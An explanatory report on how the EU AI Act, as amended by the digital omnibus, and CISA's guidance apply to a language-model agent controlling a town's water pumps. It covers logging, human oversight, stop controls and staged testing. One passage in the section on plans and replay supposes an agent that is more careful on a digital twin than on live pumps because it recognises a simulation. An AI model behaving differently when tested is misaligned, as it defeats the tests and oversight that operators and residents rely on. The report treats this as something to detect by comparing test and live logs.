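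An agent constrained by fixed limits is harder to classify. If a conventional controller kept the pressure safe whatever the agent requested, the company could argue that a failure of the agent would only waste electricity. The omnibus leaves open whether to assess the agent with or without those limits.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts pumps where a failure could endanger people | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
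| Suggests pump schedules to save money, where a failure could not endanger anyone | No | Not applicable |
| Steers the beam in a radiotherapy machine | Probably, as part of a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Serves as a safety component in factory machinery | Yes, but separate machinery rules will set the duties | By 2 August 2028 |
| Runs a research accelerator | Usually not | Not applicable |
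| Runs a snack shop or edits a database of business contacts | Usually not | Not applicable |

Annex III does not list research accelerators, and the Act also excludes AI that organisations develop and use only for scientific research. Most of the agents described so far would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if they were in Europe.

Some agents with a listed use can also be exempt. *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant chapter, includes an exception for systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment. An agent that collects last week's pressure readings for an engineer might qualify, but one that changes pump speeds would not. The company responsible must document its reasoning before release and register the system.

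### The dates after the digital omnibus

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review confirms that the postponed uses include critical infrastructure. The postponement covers the duties in Articles 9, 12, 14, 19 and 26, but not Article 60, on testing in real-world conditions, which is in a different chapter and kept the August 2026 date.

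Systems already in use get more time. If the water company puts its agent into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the company significantly changes the agent's design. Many water suppliers are public bodies, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Agents may lose this exemption quickly. Osprey's developers replaced its planner with a general coding agent within about a year, and a change that large would probably count as significant. Replacing one language model with a newer one might also count, but that is less clear.

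### Who is responsible for the pump agent

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A water company that builds an agent for its own pumps is both, so it has to design the logging and keep the logs.

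The company will probably rent the language model from a supplier. Under the omnibus, it needs a written agreement with that supplier covering the information and technical access required to comply. The company could use the agreement to obtain exact model versions and advance notice of changes. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

The water company would assess the pump agent's logging and testing itself before the agent goes live, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently needs an outside assessment. The authorities could still inspect the logging and testing later.

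### What the pump agent must log

The European Commission's *Article 12*, on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor its operation. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose.

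In an invented example, the agent slows pump P3 from 1,400 to 1,100 revolutions per minute at 2 a.m. A pressure sensor on a hill has been stuck at 3.0 bar since midnight, so the agent doesn't detect that the real pressure has fallen to 1.2 bar. At 3 a.m., a resident reports a dry tap and an operator switches back to the conventional controller.

A log that contained only "P3 set to 1,100" would hide the cause. To serve the purposes in Article 12, the company should record at least these events:

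| Purpose | Events to record |
|---|---|
| Recognising a risk | The pressure readings the agent used, when the sensor took them, each pump command and any refusal by a safety limit |
| Recognising a substantial modification | Changes to the model, instructions, tools and limits, with dates and versions |
| Monitoring by the provider | Pump speed and pressure after each command, errors, repeated attempts and corrections by operators |
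| Monitoring by the deployer | The operator's request, any approval or refusal, and the switch back to the conventional controller |

This is an interpretation, because Article 12 does not list what logs for water systems must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

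Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months may be too short for a water network, where engineers might want to compare this summer's faults with last summer's. Each company only has to keep the logs it controls, so the written agreement with the model's supplier should also cover any logs the supplier holds.

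If a deployer such as the water company had reason to think that normal use of the agent might endanger people, it would have to stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

### Human oversight does not mean approving every action

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

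Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the risk and the agent's degree of autonomy, so a person need not approve each pump command. A company could let the agent make small changes within a tested range and require approval for larger ones.

The stop control must halt the system in a safe state. For the pump agent, switching everything off could be the most dangerous option, because the town would lose water pressure. A suitable stop control would block the agent's commands and return the pumps to the conventional controller.

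Article 26 also requires the people overseeing the system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night operator who must call a manager before overruling the agent would not meet this requirement.

### Testing before release and on the live network

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a system before release against measures and probability thresholds they have set in advance. For example, the water company might require 95 per cent confidence that the agent lets the pressure fall below 2 bar on no more than 1 per cent of nights. To meet that threshold, it would need 299 independent simulated nights without such a drop. Setting the threshold first stops the company from choosing an easier one after seeing the results.

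Article 9 requires measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, but it sets no minimum level of realism for the simulator. An agent tested on a mock that always returned the same pressure would pass on all 299 nights, and the result would provide almost no evidence about a real network. The company should therefore document how closely its simulator matches past pressure readings, although the article does not explicitly require this.

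Developers can test the agent on a mock or digital twin without permission, because the Act generally excludes testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions. To test the agent on live pumps before release, the company would follow Article 60. Blue Note Logic's *Article 60* quotes the requirement to register the test and submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules. The authority must approve the plan, but The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains that 30 days without a reply count as approval unless national law requires explicit approval.

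Article 60 already applies, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far the article binds the company in December 2026. Submitting a plan now would be the cautious choice.

The company could also test the agent in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI systems. Each EU country must have one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries.

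### Plans, replay and equal behaviour

The Act does not require an agent to write a plan before it acts. A reactive pump agent could comply if its logs and oversight were good enough. The "real-world testing plan" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* describes the experiment, including its aims, methods, location and duration.

A replayable trace is not compulsory either. Article 12 requires traceability that suits the system's purpose, and a readable log of readings, commands and approvals could provide this without the complete model inputs and random-number states needed for an exact replay. Al-Refai and colleagues set a higher standard for agents in critical systems, which includes tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and records of changes to the agent's memory. Article 12 mentions none of these, although logging policy versions would help reveal a substantial modification.

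Article 9 of the Act comes closest to requiring equal behaviour in testing and production, since it requires testing to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Article 15 of the original Act also requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's lifetime. But neither article requires a company to compare test and live rates of the same behaviour, so an agent could be noticeably more careful on the twin than on the real pumps and still meet its thresholds in both places.

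The water company could use the logs to make that comparison. It would be wise to include the comparison in its Article 9 measures, because the legal tests would otherwise show little about whether the agent recognises a simulation.

### CISA's advice for industrial sites

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment, from water pumps to factory robots. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also contributed.

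CISA's guidance says language models are typically used in business networks, where they may analyse data exported from the plant, and warns that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language-model agent that sets pump speeds therefore goes well beyond that typical use. The water company could reduce the conflict with this guidance by leaving the pressure limits and emergency shutdown to conventional equipment.

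CISA recommends testing in stages, much like the progression from mock testing to live operation. Companies should start on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick changes, then use more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including some with real hardware. The AI should move to the live system only after enough of this testing, and CISA treats its first period there as further testing.

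CISA also advises against exposing production data in test environments. This advice makes it harder to build tests from real requests and pressure readings. The water company could still use past records if it removed sensitive details or protected the test system as carefully as the live one.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can review them through the company's usual procedure for approving changes. If it acts directly, the company should define when a person has to step in, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. In the pump example, a second sensor could have revealed that the first was stuck before the tap ran dry.

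CISA wants companies to log the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If the pump agent used an operator's account, the log would show the operator slowing P3. An agent can have its own identity and still follow the Berkeley workshop's advice that it have no more rights than its user, provided the log records both identities.

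CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. An agent that only advises an operator can work within this design, but one that sends commands to pumps needs some route into the network. A company that opens such a route should restrict it to the few commands the agent needs.

CISA recommends returning to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI's performance drops below a set level. Staff need to practise this fallback so they don't lose their skills, a risk the Berkeley workshop also raised. Companies should also cover AI failures in their emergency plans, including how to bypass the agent.

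### Binding duties and voluntary advice

CISA states that its guidance imposes no requirements. Breaking the AI Act's logging rules, by contrast, will carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), a post on a developers' website whose title gives the old date. The voluntary advice is nevertheless more specific on most points:

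| Subject | AI Act, for high-risk systems | CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments | None specified for testing before release | Test equipment, then realistic non-production systems, then production |
| Pass mark | Measures and thresholds set in advance | Enough testing before production, with no figure |
| Human role | People can understand, override and stop the system | A person involved in active control |
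| Log contents | Events that serve the purposes in Article 12 | Inputs, outputs, times and a separate AI identity |
| Keeping logs | At least six months | No period given |
| Fallback | A halt in a safe state | Conventional automation or manual operation |

A water company could use CISA's advice to fill in details that the Act leaves open. It can also make some of that advice binding on its suppliers by contract. CISA recommends terms that require suppliers to disclose how their products use AI and that let the operator switch the AI features off.

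### Technical standards for logging

The Act's general wording makes technical standards important. If a company follows an official "harmonised" standard, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, the water company has to decide for itself which events to log and defend that choice.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* reported that no ISO standard for such logging was final in May 2026. Two months later, the European Union cited delays in standards as one reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems.

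Existing documents cover only part of the problem. CISA points to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, on securing AI models and systems and protecting their data, but warns that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, not industrial equipment. OpenTelemetry, the format Chronicle uses for its traces, can make logs easier to exchange, but using it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

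The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring AI systems after release. Because these may arrive only three months before the rules start to apply to the pump agent, the company should design its logs without waiting for the template. Logging too much at first is easier to correct than finding a reading missing after an accident.

### Cost

The European Union has accepted part of the complaint about cost. In the omnibus, it acknowledges that compliance was more burdensome than expected and attributes this to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The omnibus lets smaller companies use simplified technical documents.

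Storing the logs costs little. If the pump agent made 1,000 model calls a day, each with 100,000 tokens of input, the text would be about 400 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes over six months, which an ordinary laptop could hold. Staff time costs much more, because somebody has to choose which events to log, test the logging, document the system and investigate problems. Some of this work would be necessary even without the Act, since engineers need the same records to repair a faulty agent.

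### Privacy and security

Employers can also use logs against workers. A manager could monitor operators through the pump agent's log, which would show what each one typed and how quickly they approved requests. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

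In a water network, the technical data in a log may be even more sensitive than the names. CISA warns that attackers can use collected operational data to plan more precise attacks. A log of pump speeds and pressures could show them which pump the town depends on most and when the pressure is lowest.

These are good reasons to protect the logs, but not to stop keeping them. The company could store them on its own servers, record who opens them, and replace names with codes, keeping the key separately. Investigators could then follow one operator's actions without learning who the person was unless they needed to. Some risk would remain, because a log detailed enough to explain an accident is also useful to an attacker.

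### Logs that nobody reads

A company can record every approval without exercising much oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU discussion site, distinguishes between documenting that oversight took place and showing what it involved. In its example, a doctor overrides an AI recommendation, and six months later the hospital may need to know what the doctor saw, which model version produced the recommendation and what other information was available.

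For the pump agent, the company should save the whole approval screen, including the proposed speed, the pressure reading and the reading's age, rather than just "approved at 01:58". An investigator could then tell whether the operator overlooked a warning or never received one.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system while it runs, though logs can be valuable even if nobody reads them until something goes wrong. Software can do most of the routine log checking. Real pressure readings fluctuate slightly, so a simple rule could flag any sensor that reports exactly the same value for an hour. This rule would have caught the stuck sensor at 1 a.m., an hour before the agent slowed the pump.

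CISA recommends showing such warnings on the screens operators already use, but cautions that false alarms distract people and can cause further mistakes. The company should therefore measure how often its warnings are correct and remove rules that rarely find a real fault. It could also test human approval by adding a few unsafe pump requests to simulator training exercises and counting how many the operators reject.
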